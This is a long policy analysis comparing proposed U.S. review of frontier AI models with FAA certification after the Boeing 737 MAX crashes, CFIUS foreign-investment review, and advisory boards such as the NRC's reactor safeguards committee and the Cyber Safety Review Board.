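A manufacturer knows what standards its airplane has to meet long before the FAA decides whether to certify it, but an AI developer that joins the review under Executive Order 14409 doesn't know the standard for its model in advance, because the benchmark is classified.

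The FAA's authority continues after an airplane enters service. If the agency finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive to correct it. In the late 1990s, the National Academies reported that the FAA's certification service prioritized this work over writing rules or certifying new products because it had the greatest immediate effect on safety.

### Why manufacturers' employees act for the FAA

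Federal law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private parties. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, a manufacturer runs a unit whose members make findings for the agency. Boeing engineers outside the unit supply data, and the unit determines whether the design complies, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. The unit's members legally represent the FAA but are employed by Boeing.

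The FAA delegates mainly because it has too few engineers. According to the blog, it has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, including the people who know its designs best. Most aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA also wanted to delegate more over time. In May 2017, two months after it certified the MAX, GAMA's *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification* described a transition to "progressively less direct involvement" by the agency in checking compliance.

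The FAA still sets the standards and decides which tasks to delegate. It can also reserve particular findings for its own engineers, and it audits the manufacturer's unit. These duties require staff. The international team found that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Those engineers had to review the reserved items and supervise Boeing's work, with two technical staff assigned to each Boeing airplane program.

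The reporting line had also changed. Before 2004, engineers paid by manufacturers to do this work reported directly to the FAA, according to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). By the time of the MAX, members of Boeing's unit were supposed to try to resolve questions within the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers to understand one of the agency's documented methods, but had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The international team worried that these rules kept concerns from reaching the FAA.

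### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design must show that the changed parts and anything they affect comply, but does not have to reassess the rest. Boeing was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training 737 pilots in a simulator.

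The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down even if the airplane was flying normally.

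Boeing mentioned the software to the FAA in two lines of a 482-slide presentation at a technical meeting in May 2012, according to a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, as described by Bloomberg (Insurance Journal, 2020). The slides presented the software as a minor change to an existing system that operated only at high speeds.

Boeing staff knew of a more serious problem that year. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013, a Boeing employee representing the FAA also agreed to a plan not to emphasize MCAS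 as a new function, because emphasizing it could have "a greater certification and training impact".

In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer, the adjustable surface on the tail, more than four times as far. Boeing still assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction within four seconds, so it gave the system a safety rating that avoided more complex assessments. Boeing did not point out the changes to the FAA's certification engineers. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about them, but the official who soon afterward approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals did not.

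Boeing's safety assessment was also out of date. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing last updated it for Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the airplane with Revision E. Boeing saw no need to revise the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. The FAA received information about possible hazards too late to influence the design.

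The FAA initially let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans and delegated more as the work went on. The agency first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself, then delegated those too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, states that Boeing certified 96% of the MAX's parts itself. That figure counts parts rather than certification plans, so both could be right, but the 40% figure comes from a team that examined the certification records.

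### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep the nose up. The same airplane had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognized the problem and told the crew which switches to use. That flight's captain did not record in the maintenance log that the crew had used the switches.

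Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions to the flight manual. Its certification engineers also reviewed MCAS in detail for the first time. They met with Boeing several times in January 2019 and drafted a report concluding that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second crash happened.

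On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another false sensor reading had set off MCAS. Boeing had been working toward an April 12 deadline to redesign the software. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

### What the investigations found

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, but that the process was inadequate for adding new technology to an old design. The FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and since Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, the agency did not focus on it. The inspector general also found that members of Boeing's certification unit were not independent enough.

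The international team also warned that regulations cannot cover every scenario as airplane systems become more complex and interact in unexpected ways, so an airplane can meet every regulation and still be unsafe. It recommended evaluating how each change affects the whole airplane, including the crew. Boeing had instead split its safety analysis of MCAS among several documents and reused assumptions about pilots from earlier 737s without properly testing them.

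In a 2020 report, the House committee's Democratic staff blamed both Boeing's "culture of concealment" and an FAA that had grown too close to the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year, a Boeing representative raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but only inside the company. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

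The House report called the FAA's delegation excessive, whereas the international team wrote that extensive delegation is not unsafe in itself if the agency stays engaged. Both had some reason to favor their conclusions, because the House staff were making a case for legislation and most of the aviation authorities on the team delegate work themselves. The record supports the team's view that the FAA's biggest problem was not knowing what it was delegating. The agency delegated the MCAS documents without knowing how powerful the software had become, and the team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. However, closer involvement would have helped less if managers had overruled the engineers who found a problem.

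### The 2020 reforms and Boeing's recovered authority

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protections for whistleblowers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. It also let the FAA impose larger fines on manufacturers that pressure the employees representing the agency. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing agreed in February 2021 to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure.

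To address the problem of the 482 slides, one provision required the FAA to make any manufacturer that wants to modify an approved airliner list all known new systems and intended changes in a single document at the start, according to the act's text as reproduced by CustomsMobile. This would make a system like MCAS harder to overlook than it was in a presentation. But the list covers only what the manufacturer knows at the time, and Boeing made its most dangerous change to MCAS years after applying.

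The reforms have been slow. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's 2021 recommendations but set target dates almost five years away for many. The inspector general's website lists two as open, including an update of the Changed Product Rule. After the act passed, a Senate Commerce Committee whistleblower report described undue pressure at Boeing as a continuing problem that the FAA was investigating.

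In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the task of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. The agency tried to return this work to Boeing in 2023, but the inspector general found that it had no objective criteria for doing so and had based its 787 decision on only three inspections, according to View from the Wing. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight.

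From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July 2026 that about eight months of data had shown comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA did the work. Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates on July 20, while the FAA continued to inspect and audit its production. The FAA had renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years in May 2025.

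The alternating weeks were a sensible test of how well finished airplanes matched the approved design, though Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing results. MCAS, however, was a flaw in the design itself, so an inspector could have correctly confirmed that a new MAX matched its design and still missed the danger.

### Advice that requires an answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transportation accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. It is separate from the FAA and cannot change a regulation or ground an airplane. The board writes in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

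The NTSB's advice carries a duty to respond, the third of the five levels of authority. When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, whose department includes the FAA, federal law gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing. The secretary must say whether they will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, according to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*. They must also propose a timetable for anything they adopt and give reasons for anything they refuse. *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation's own policy, shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

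The secretary must also report to Congress on the recommendations, and the NTSB has 90 days to send the responsible committees its comments on that report, according to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*. This duty is much stronger than the one under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, because the secretary must answer the NTSB within 90 days and the NTSB can tell lawmakers if it thinks the answer is poor.

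By about 2019 the NTSB had issued more than 14,900 recommendations since its founding, and recipients had acted favorably on over 80% of them, according to ISHN, a trade publication. The figure covers all transportation, not only aviation, and does not measure how quickly recipients acted. *Up in the Air*, a 2025 investigation by the Arnolt Center, found that agencies eventually adopt most recommendations but never carry out many others. Hundreds more wait for years while agencies weigh the benefits against the cost. A high adoption rate does not prove that the duty to respond causes adoption, because the NTSB's technical reputation and the publicity around a crash also put pressure on agencies.

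The MAX shows that good safety advice is not always enough. In 2006, the NTSB concluded that safety-critical systems need continued assessment throughout an airplane's life. It was especially concerned about assessments that left out failures in how people and systems interact. A decade later, Boeing's assessment of MCAS relied on an assumption about pilots that the company's own simulator test had contradicted.

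### Lessons for AI reviewers

Several proposals for overseeing AI draw on the Boeing 737 MAX case. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that auditors must be independent third parties. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* treats the crashes as a failure of delegated oversight, citing reports that Boeing managers discouraged employees from raising problems with the software. It also describes a 2012 investigation that found FAA managers had overridden their staff's efforts to hold Boeing accountable.

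The FAA's engineers did not work for Boeing, but they could not assess changes they had not heard about, so independence alone would not have solved the agency's problem. An outside AI auditor who sees only the tests a developer selects could be just as poorly informed. The auditors promised under the White House accord will also depend on the companies for their fees.

The FAA's experience suggests that a reviewer could require a developer to list every significant difference between a new model and the previous one, including changes to its training, tools and safeguards, and to update the list until release. For example, a developer might submit a model for testing and then train it further to improve its coding. If the extra training also made it much better at hacking, the earlier results would no longer describe the model the public will get. The reviewer would need to know about the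 change and have time to repeat the tests.

A developer's safety staff should also be able to contact the reviewer without going through their managers. The reviewer needs enough experts to repeat the most important tests, even if it accepts the developer's results for the rest. The FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few experts, and the EU's AI Office could face the same problem.

Developers can also use techniques from aviation themselves. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a framework for internal audits of AI systems, recommends learning from the aerospace industry's design checklists and traceable records. It acknowledges that this is harder with AI, because developers often struggle to trace where large datasets came from or to interpret a model's weights.

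### Where the comparison fails

The most basic difference is legal. The FAA delegates a power it already has, so it could take back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for more than six years. CAISI has no power to approve models, and a developer that tests its own model is not acting for the government, so CAISI has delegated nothing that it could take back if it lost confidence in those tests.

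Aircraft designs also change much more slowly than AI models. The Boeing 737 MAX took about five years to certify, even though it was a new version of a 50-year-old airplane. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a review as long as the MAX's would finish after the model was obsolete.

Aviation regulators have evidence from many years of aircraft service. Over a five-year period before the MAX review, airliners worldwide averaged about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Designers of critical systems work to a limit of one failure per billion hours of use. AI reviewers have no comparable record for a new model, and its failure rate in ordinary use would be a poor guide to how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it.

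Updates to an airplane are relatively rare, and engineers can usually identify which parts a change affects. The Changed Product Rule depends on engineers being able to do this, and the rule still failed with MCAS. Further training of an AI model can alter weights throughout the model and change abilities that the developer did not mean to affect, so a reviewer cannot safely skip any part of an updated model on the assumption that it is unaffected.

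## Foreign investment review as a model of joint decision

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is an interagency body whose nine members jointly review foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks, whereas the FDA and the FAA each make decisions within a single agency. The committee can clear a deal, attach binding conditions to it, or send it to the president, who can block it. Companies can usually choose whether to file, but the committee can investigate a deal they did not report, even years later.

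### From an executive order to a statute

President Gerald Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States by executive order in 1975 (White House, *Foreign Investment in the United States*). The committee had no statute behind it that could stop a purchase until 1988, when Congress amended the Defense Production Act to let the president block one. The act let "the President or the President's designee" investigate deals (U.S. Code, 2006).

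The committee worked in relative obscurity until 2006, when Dubai Ports World proposed to take over commercial operations at six American ports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020). The next year Congress gave the committee a basis in statute. A 2018 law extended its reviews to some real estate purchases and to some investments that do not give the buyer control. Efforts to change the law have generally been responses to particular controversial deals, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

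Ford's order, as amended, still sets much of the committee's procedure. Presidents can therefore adjust its procedures without Congress, but they cannot abolish the committee by revoking the order.

### The members and the intelligence assessment

The treasury secretary chairs the committee. The other voting members are the heads of the State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the U.S. trade representative and the director of the White House science office. The agriculture secretary joins for deals involving farming. For each case, the Treasury picks one or more lead agencies. Any member may make its own inquiries, but it must communicate with the companies through the lead agency or with the lead agency present.

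The director of national intelligence is a nonvoting member of the committee that reviews foreign investment. Under the U.S. Code, the director must analyze the threat posed by a deal within 30 days after the committee accepts the filing, and must identify gaps in the intelligence. The committee must protect the independence of this analysis, and the director has no other policy role in the case. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the NSA director both helps develop the test for AI models and decides which models are covered. Separating analysis from policy in foreign investment cases makes it harder for an agency to shape the evidence to fit the outcome it wants, although the intelligence director still works for the president, who may make the final decision.

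### A case and its clock

Suppose a Japanese company wants to buy an American maker of radar parts. If the two companies file a full notice, the case can go through five stages:

1. **Filing.** The companies submit the notice together, and their chief executives or delegates certify that it is accurate and complete. If the companies agree that the deal falls within the committee's authority, the committee has 10 business days to accept the notice or comment on it.
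2. **Review.** The committee has up to 45 days to assess the deal.
3. **Investigation.** If concerns remain, the committee has up to 45 more days. Under the White House's *Further Amendment of Executive Order 11858* (2008), a single member can force an investigation by telling the chair that the deal threatens national security and that nothing has yet resolved the threat.
4. **Extension.** In extraordinary circumstances, the chair can add 15 days at the lead agency's request.
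5. **Presidential decision.** If the committee refers the deal to the president, the president has 15 days to announce a decision.

The longest case therefore takes 45 + 45 + 15 + 15 = 120 days from acceptance. The committee can suspend a pending deal during that time. For a simple deal, the companies can submit a declaration of about five pages instead of a full notice, and the committee must respond within 30 days. It may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review or tell the companies that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration.

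A review can take longer than its original deadlines. With the committee's permission, companies can withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the review period. The review period also pauses when Congress fails to fund the government, which happened three times in 2025 and 2026 for a total of more than 120 days.

### Consensus and conditions

The committee works by consensus. To clear a deal after a review or investigation, the chair and the lead agency must certify to Congress that no national security concerns remain unresolved. A member who still has such a concern must recommend suspending the deal, imposing conditions or referring it to the president, and must contribute to a written analysis of the risk. If the committee cannot agree, members who favor a different action must justify it in writing. If the committee cannot decide whether to recommend blocking the deal, it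 sends a report to the president. One agency therefore cannot block a deal by itself, but it can stop the others from clearing the deal without resolving its concern.

The president may block a deal only after finding credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security and that other laws do not provide adequate protection. The committee can clear a deal or impose conditions itself, but it can only recommend a prohibition to the president.

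An agency that wants conditions placed on an investment must first explain the threat, the weakness that a buyer could exploit and the possible consequences. If the committee approves the proposed conditions, the lead agency negotiates them with the companies. The committee can also impose conditions without the companies' agreement. In either case, it must consider whether the conditions will be effective and whether officials can verify and enforce them.

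Conditions imposed in 2025 included keeping the buyer's staff away from certain technology, separating computer networks, and appointing a security officer or board member approved by the government. The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each new agreement. They can demand reports, inspect facilities and recommend penalties. The CFIUS annual report for 2025 lists 40 site visits during the year and 234 agreements and conditions under monitoring at the end of it. Most companies therefore received no visit that year, and officials had to rely on reports, audits and other checks.

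If companies hire an outside monitor, the committee must ensure that the monitor owes them no fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put their interests first. The White House accord on AI has no such rule for auditors.

### The figures for 2025

The committee handled 347 filings in 2025, counting both notices and declarations. Most of the more serious cases appear among the notices:

| Measure | 2025 |
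| --- | --- |
| Full notices | 207 |
| Short declarations | 140 |
| Notices that led to an investigation | 114 |
| Investigations extended by 15 days | 8 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn notices later refiled | 51 |
| Notices with conditions or other security measures | 25 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 |

The committee cleared 67% of deals within the first 30 days for a declaration or 45 days for a notice, not counting days when funding lapses stopped the clock. Only 15 notices ended with the committee clearing a deal under a mitigation agreement, a negotiated set of security conditions. The count of 25 also includes temporary protections, conditions on abandoned deals and the two decisions in which the president ordered a foreign buyer to give up an American business.

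Presidents made nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025. That number understates the committee's influence, because companies often drop deals before the president gets involved. In 2025, companies abandoned seven deals after the committee either found no conditions that would resolve its concerns or proposed conditions the companies would not accept.

Most withdrawals did not end the deal. The companies usually wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. According to Clifford Chance (2026), the long government shutdown in late 2025 probably contributed to the rise in withdrawals and extensions, so that year's figures may overstate how often the normal timetable is too short.

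### Ralls and the right to see the evidence

In March 2012, Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies set up to develop wind farms in Oregon. The sites were near a naval installation, and Ralls had not sought clearance before the purchase. The committee issued temporary orders that restricted Ralls's access to the sites and stopped construction, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

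The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal or the findings behind it. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that courts could still review whether the government had followed a fair process. It ruled that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. Before the president acted, the government should have given Ralls notice of the planned action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

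Ralls had already met with the committee and given it information. The court found this insufficient because Ralls "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns (quoted in Squire Patton Boggs, 2014). The judges also rejected the argument that Ralls had given up its rights by not seeking approval first. Lawfare notes that the committee's rules allowed companies to file before or after a purchase.

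The *Ralls* ruling gives companies limited protection. It does not entitle them to classified evidence, and a president who hears a company's rebuttal can still reach the same decision. Most companies file for review before a deal closes, when they do not yet own the property, so it is unclear how much the ruling helps them, according to Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014).

An AI developer would probably have the strongest claim to similar rights after releasing a model, when an order would disrupt an existing business. The developer would first have to persuade a court that the order took away a protected interest. Even if it succeeded, the government could withhold the classified benchmark results that mattered most.

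### Two presidents and one steel company

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel announced a bid of nearly $15 billion for U.S. Steel. President Biden pledged during his campaign to reject it, according to Thompson Hine's *Biden Blocks the Proposed Sale of U.S. Steel to Japanese-Based Nippon Steel* (2025). The companies filed a voluntary notice in March 2024, and the case remained open until December 23, far longer than a single review period allows.

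On that day the committee told the companies that it had not reached a consensus and had referred the case to Biden, according to U.S. Steel (2024). Press reports summarized by Linklaters named the trade representative, Katherine Tai, and the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, as opponents of the deal. The Defense, Justice, State and Treasury departments reportedly did not share their objections.

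Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel on January 3, 2025, and gave the companies 30 days to abandon it. In a joint statement, the companies said the process "was manipulated to advance President Biden's political agenda" (Nippon Steel, 2025). Trade experts warned that the decision could damage the committee's legitimacy, according to S&P Global's *Experts warn Biden’s blocking of US Steel-Nippon Deal potentially damaging* (2025).

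In April, President Trump ordered the committee to review the deal again from the beginning. On May 21 it gave him a recommendation that included every member agency's position and reasons. In his June 13 order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), Trump affirmed Biden's finding that the buyer might threaten national security, but found that conditions could adequately reduce the risk. He allowed the purchase on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and continue to comply with it. The order did not include the agreement's terms.

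The two presidents made the same legal finding about the risk but disagreed about whether conditions could deal with it. Biden's campaign pledge and the reported lack of opposition from the Defense Department support the companies' complaint that his decision was political, but do not prove it, because a president could reasonably worry about steel supply even if defense officials did not. A supporter of the process could also argue that Trump's decision showed the process is flexible, since the deal went ahead with protections. But that flexibility also means that when the committee is divided, a company's result may depend on who is president.

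### Why companies file when they do not have to

The law requires a filing for certain investments in critical technologies and for some investments by buyers linked to foreign governments. Most other filings are voluntary. Companies identified only 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 as mandatory.

Companies file voluntarily partly because the committee can call in an unreported deal for review, and this power never expires (HSF Kramer, *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, 2026). If a buyer skips the review, combines two businesses and shares their technology, the president might order it to separate the businesses years later.

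Clearance removes most of that risk. It gives a deal a "safe harbor", meaning the committee and the president will not normally reopen it. They can if the companies gave false information, left out something important or seriously broke an agreement. This gives companies a reason to file and to be honest when they do.

The committee looks for unreported deals. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible ones through tips, news reports, commercial databases and classified intelligence. It examined 90 of them more closely, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. The committee may therefore be unlikely to demand a filing for any particular deal, but a forced sale can be expensive enough to make filing worthwhile.

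Voluntary AI review gives developers much less in return for cooperating, because the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 provides no safe harbor from a later order like the one against Anthropic. Developers may cooperate out of fear, but they cannot get the certainty that attracts companies to foreign investment review.

Congress could offer that certainty by giving officials a defined power to restrict dangerous models and limiting when they could use it against models that had passed review. This safe harbor would have to be narrower than the one for investments because a model can change after its review. The law could let officials reopen a case if the developer gave false information or retrained the model, or if users discovered a dangerous ability.

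A power to act later would also do little about open models, because nobody can recall them the way a president can order a buyer to sell a company.

### Using the committee or its methods for AI

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranks the committee among the somewhat less promising tools for AI oversight, behind export controls and several others. Its main limitation is that it can review only foreign investments. The committee could impose conditions on a foreign fund that bought a large stake in an American developer, but it could not review a model simply because the developer planned to release it.

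A new body that used the committee's methods would avoid this limitation. The interagency review that the White House considered in May 2026 somewhat resembled the committee's process, because several security offices would have examined models before release. The James Madison Institute objected that giving the NSA and the national cyber director's office first access would effectively require government approval. Executive Order 14409 did not adopt the committee's most distinctive features, which are binding conditions, a duty to explain disagreements in writing and a deadline for a final decision.

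On an AI committee, CAISI could supply a technical assessment without voting, as the intelligence director does in investment cases. The voting members, which would include the Commerce Department, could then clear a model, negotiate conditions such as limiting its hacking tools to approved customers, or refer a disagreement to the president.

Speed would be a serious problem, since even the 45-day first stage is longer than the government's current maximum access period. A short declaration could help developers whose new model differs little from an earlier one, though reviewers would have to check that the two are similar. Still, a public timetable would be better for customers than an unexpected shutdown. War on the Rocks warns that sudden government restrictions could push businesses and foreign governments toward cheaper Chinese models.

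Secrecy would make it hard to tell whether officials treated competing developers equally. The investment committee must generally keep even the existence of a filing confidential, but its governing law, regulations and annual statistics are public, and members of Congress can request briefings on completed cases. The AI framework keeps its procedures secret as well as its cases, so adopting the investment committee's disclosure rules would make the process more open.

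Requiring nine members to agree would make it harder for one hostile agency to punish a developer. It would protect developers much less from a hostile president, who could appoint most of the members and settle their disagreements. Congress could reduce this danger by letting courts review the evidence for a decision to block a model. It has not allowed such review for decisions to block foreign investments.

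## Boards created by statute and boards created by order

The foreign investment committee worked under an executive order for 32 years before Congress established it by statute. Other boards that existed only by order have ended much sooner. In January 2025, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed every member of two such boards in one memo. One board investigated cyber incidents and the other advised on AI. That May, President Trump ordered cuts to a much older committee on nuclear reactors, but the committee kept its main duties because Congress had written them into law.

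### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

Nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission gets advice on reactor safety from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress created in September 1957, according to the legislative history in Justia's *2010 US Code*.

The law that created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2039*, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appoint up to 15 members to four-year terms. The members choose their own chair and receive a daily fee. They must review the safety studies and license applications that the commission refers to them, and advise it on reactor hazards and the adequacy of safety standards. A second provision of the Atomic Energy Act adds to these duties. According to NRC's *Advisory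 Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the two provisions require the committee, at a minimum, to review and report on new reactors and proposed safety standards.

If a company applies to build a reactor with an unfamiliar cooling system, for example, the NRC's staff examine the application and the committee reviews it separately. Most of the committee's meetings are open, and anyone may ask to speak. The committee reports directly to the commissioners, so staff who disagree with its advice cannot soften it before the commissioners see it. FACA covers the committee, so the public can generally read its reports.

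The committee cannot refuse a license, and the commissioners may reject its advice. As with the FDA's committees, a decision that matches the advice does not prove that the advice influenced it.

### What the 2025 order changed

Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC, on May 23, 2025. Under the order, the commission must cut the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations", and the committee's reviews of permits and licenses should focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (GovInfo, 2025).

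The NRC published a rule to carry this out on November 17, 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* describes the changes:

| Subject | Before the rule | Under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications for new reactors | Committee review required | Review still required, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues |
| License renewals | The commission had to refer them to the committee | No required referral |
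| NRC research on reactor safety | Committee review every three years | No regular review |
| Committee proposals for new NRC rules | The commission had to respond within 90 days | No right to a response |
| Number of members | Up to 15, with no minimum | Between 7 and 15 |

The rule also drops language about referring license amendments to the committee, and it excludes subjects such as physical security and emergency planning outside the plant. The commission can still ask for any particular review. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17.

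The committee kept the work that the statute requires but lost work that rested on the commission's own regulations. The most important loss is the duty to respond within 90 days. On proposals for new rules, the committee would drop from the third of the five levels of authority, advice with a duty to respond, to the second.

Congress has narrowed the committee's duties too. In 1977 it required the committee to study reactor safety research and report on it every year, but it removed that requirement in 1998, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile. The statute therefore did not specifically protect the committee's reviews of research when Trump issued his order. It did not protect the committee's size either. It caps membership at 15 but sets no minimum, so the commission had already been able to let membership fall to nine.

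The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule directs the committee's expertise to the issues where it matters most and helps the commission make timely decisions. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also spoke favorably of it. One reasonable argument for the rule is that experts who spend less time on routine renewals have more time for new designs. But a renewal keeps an aging reactor running for years, and under the rule the committee would examine one only if the commission asked. The NRC estimates modest savings of about $390,000 a year, at a 7% discount rate.

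The House has passed a bill that would write the order's instruction about the committee into law, but the Senate has not acted on it. If it becomes law, a future president might need Congress's agreement to give the committee a broader role.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacks and recommended ways to prevent similar ones. President Biden provided for it in a 2021 executive order, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. It advised the secretary of homeland security and the president, according to Security Magazine's *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* (2025).

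The Cyber Safety Review Board's 15 members included federal officials, who knew what the government had learned about an attack, and security experts from private companies, who knew how companies' systems worked. Because the board was created by executive order, it had no subpoena power and depended on the companies it investigated to cooperate.

Having industry members also created conflicts of interest. Chris Krebs, for example, was an executive at SentinelOne, which competes with Microsoft in security software. When a board like this investigates a member's employer or competitor, that member needs to step aside, or the company has an easy reason to dismiss the findings. Each recusal also deprives the board of expertise, a trade-off the FDA faces too.

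The board's early investigations covered Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, and the hacking group Lapsus$, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS guts board investigating Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon*. It then investigated a 2023 breach of email accounts hosted by Microsoft. In its 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The board could not make Microsoft change anything, but a public finding like this gives customers, including the government, a reason to demand better security.

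By January 2025 the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state that had broken into major American telephone companies. On January 20 the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* notes that his memo did not name the board. The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and focus on national security.

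The dismissals stopped the investigation without anyone having to revoke Biden's order. Huffman told members they could reapply, but new appointments would not have quickly restored what the board had lost. One dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to settle on how to investigate and that its review of Salt Typhoon was still at an early stage. Katie Moussouris, a former member, thought new members would probably have to start from scratch, even with notes from the interviews (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)).

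Critics focused on the unfinished investigation. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, feared that the purge would delay it (SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire*). Daniel Cuthbert, who co-chaired a British government advisory board on cybersecurity, said the investigation's report would have been vitally important to many countries besides the United States (Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*).

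Some government work on the attack continued after the dismissals. Most staff at CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director kept their jobs, as did the leaders of the intelligence agencies' cyber work. But those agencies may also have missed warning signs or given poor advice before the attack, so they have less reason than a board with outside members to publish a frank account.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

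The Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024, following Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transportation. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as well as academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials.

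In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that recommended responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. The board did not test models or review them before release.

About nine months after the department announced the board, Huffman's memo ended its members' terms, along with those of the members of every other advisory committee in the department. That same month, Trump rescinded the Biden AI order that had led to the board, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

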